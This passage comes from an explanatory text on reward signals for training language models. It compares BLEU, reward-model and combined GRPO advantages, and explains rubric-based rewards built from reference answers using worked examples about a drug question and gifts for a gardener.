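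Converting each set of scores to GRPO advantages and averaging them instead gives −0.27 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.81 for C and −0.72 for D. Training now suppresses the false answer and reinforces the correct paraphrase, though it reinforces the incomplete answer C more. The combination is better than BLEU alone but, in this case, worse than the reward model alone. It would be more useful if the reward model overrated answers that BLEU penalises, such as long ones that share little with the reference. In the same way, adding BERTScore stopped BLEURT from rewarding the hotel sentences.

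Ito and colleagues describe reference-free metrics that learn to predict a reference-based score from the input and output alone, much as rerankers do. Such metrics can inherit the errors of that score.

Rubrics use the reference in a more selective way. A person or a model turns the reference answer into a list of criteria, and a judge checks each one separately. If cₖ is 1 when an answer meets criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, the reward can be

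R = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ.

For the drug question, a rubric might give a weight of 2 to calling the drug safe and a weight of 1 to referring to children under five. B then scores 1, C and D score 0.67, and A scores 0.33. This ranking is much better than ROUGE's because wording no longer counts, provided the judge reads each answer correctly. Shi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gunjal and colleagues, among others, that uses rubrics as rewards and sometimes derives them from reference answers.

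Whoever writes the rubric has to decide which features of the reference matter. If the question is about gifts for a gardener and the reference is "gloves", the criterion "suggests gloves" would be nearly as narrow as an exact match. The criterion "suggests something a gardener would use" would also accept bulbs and a bird feeder, but a model can't tell from the word "gloves" alone which criterion to write.
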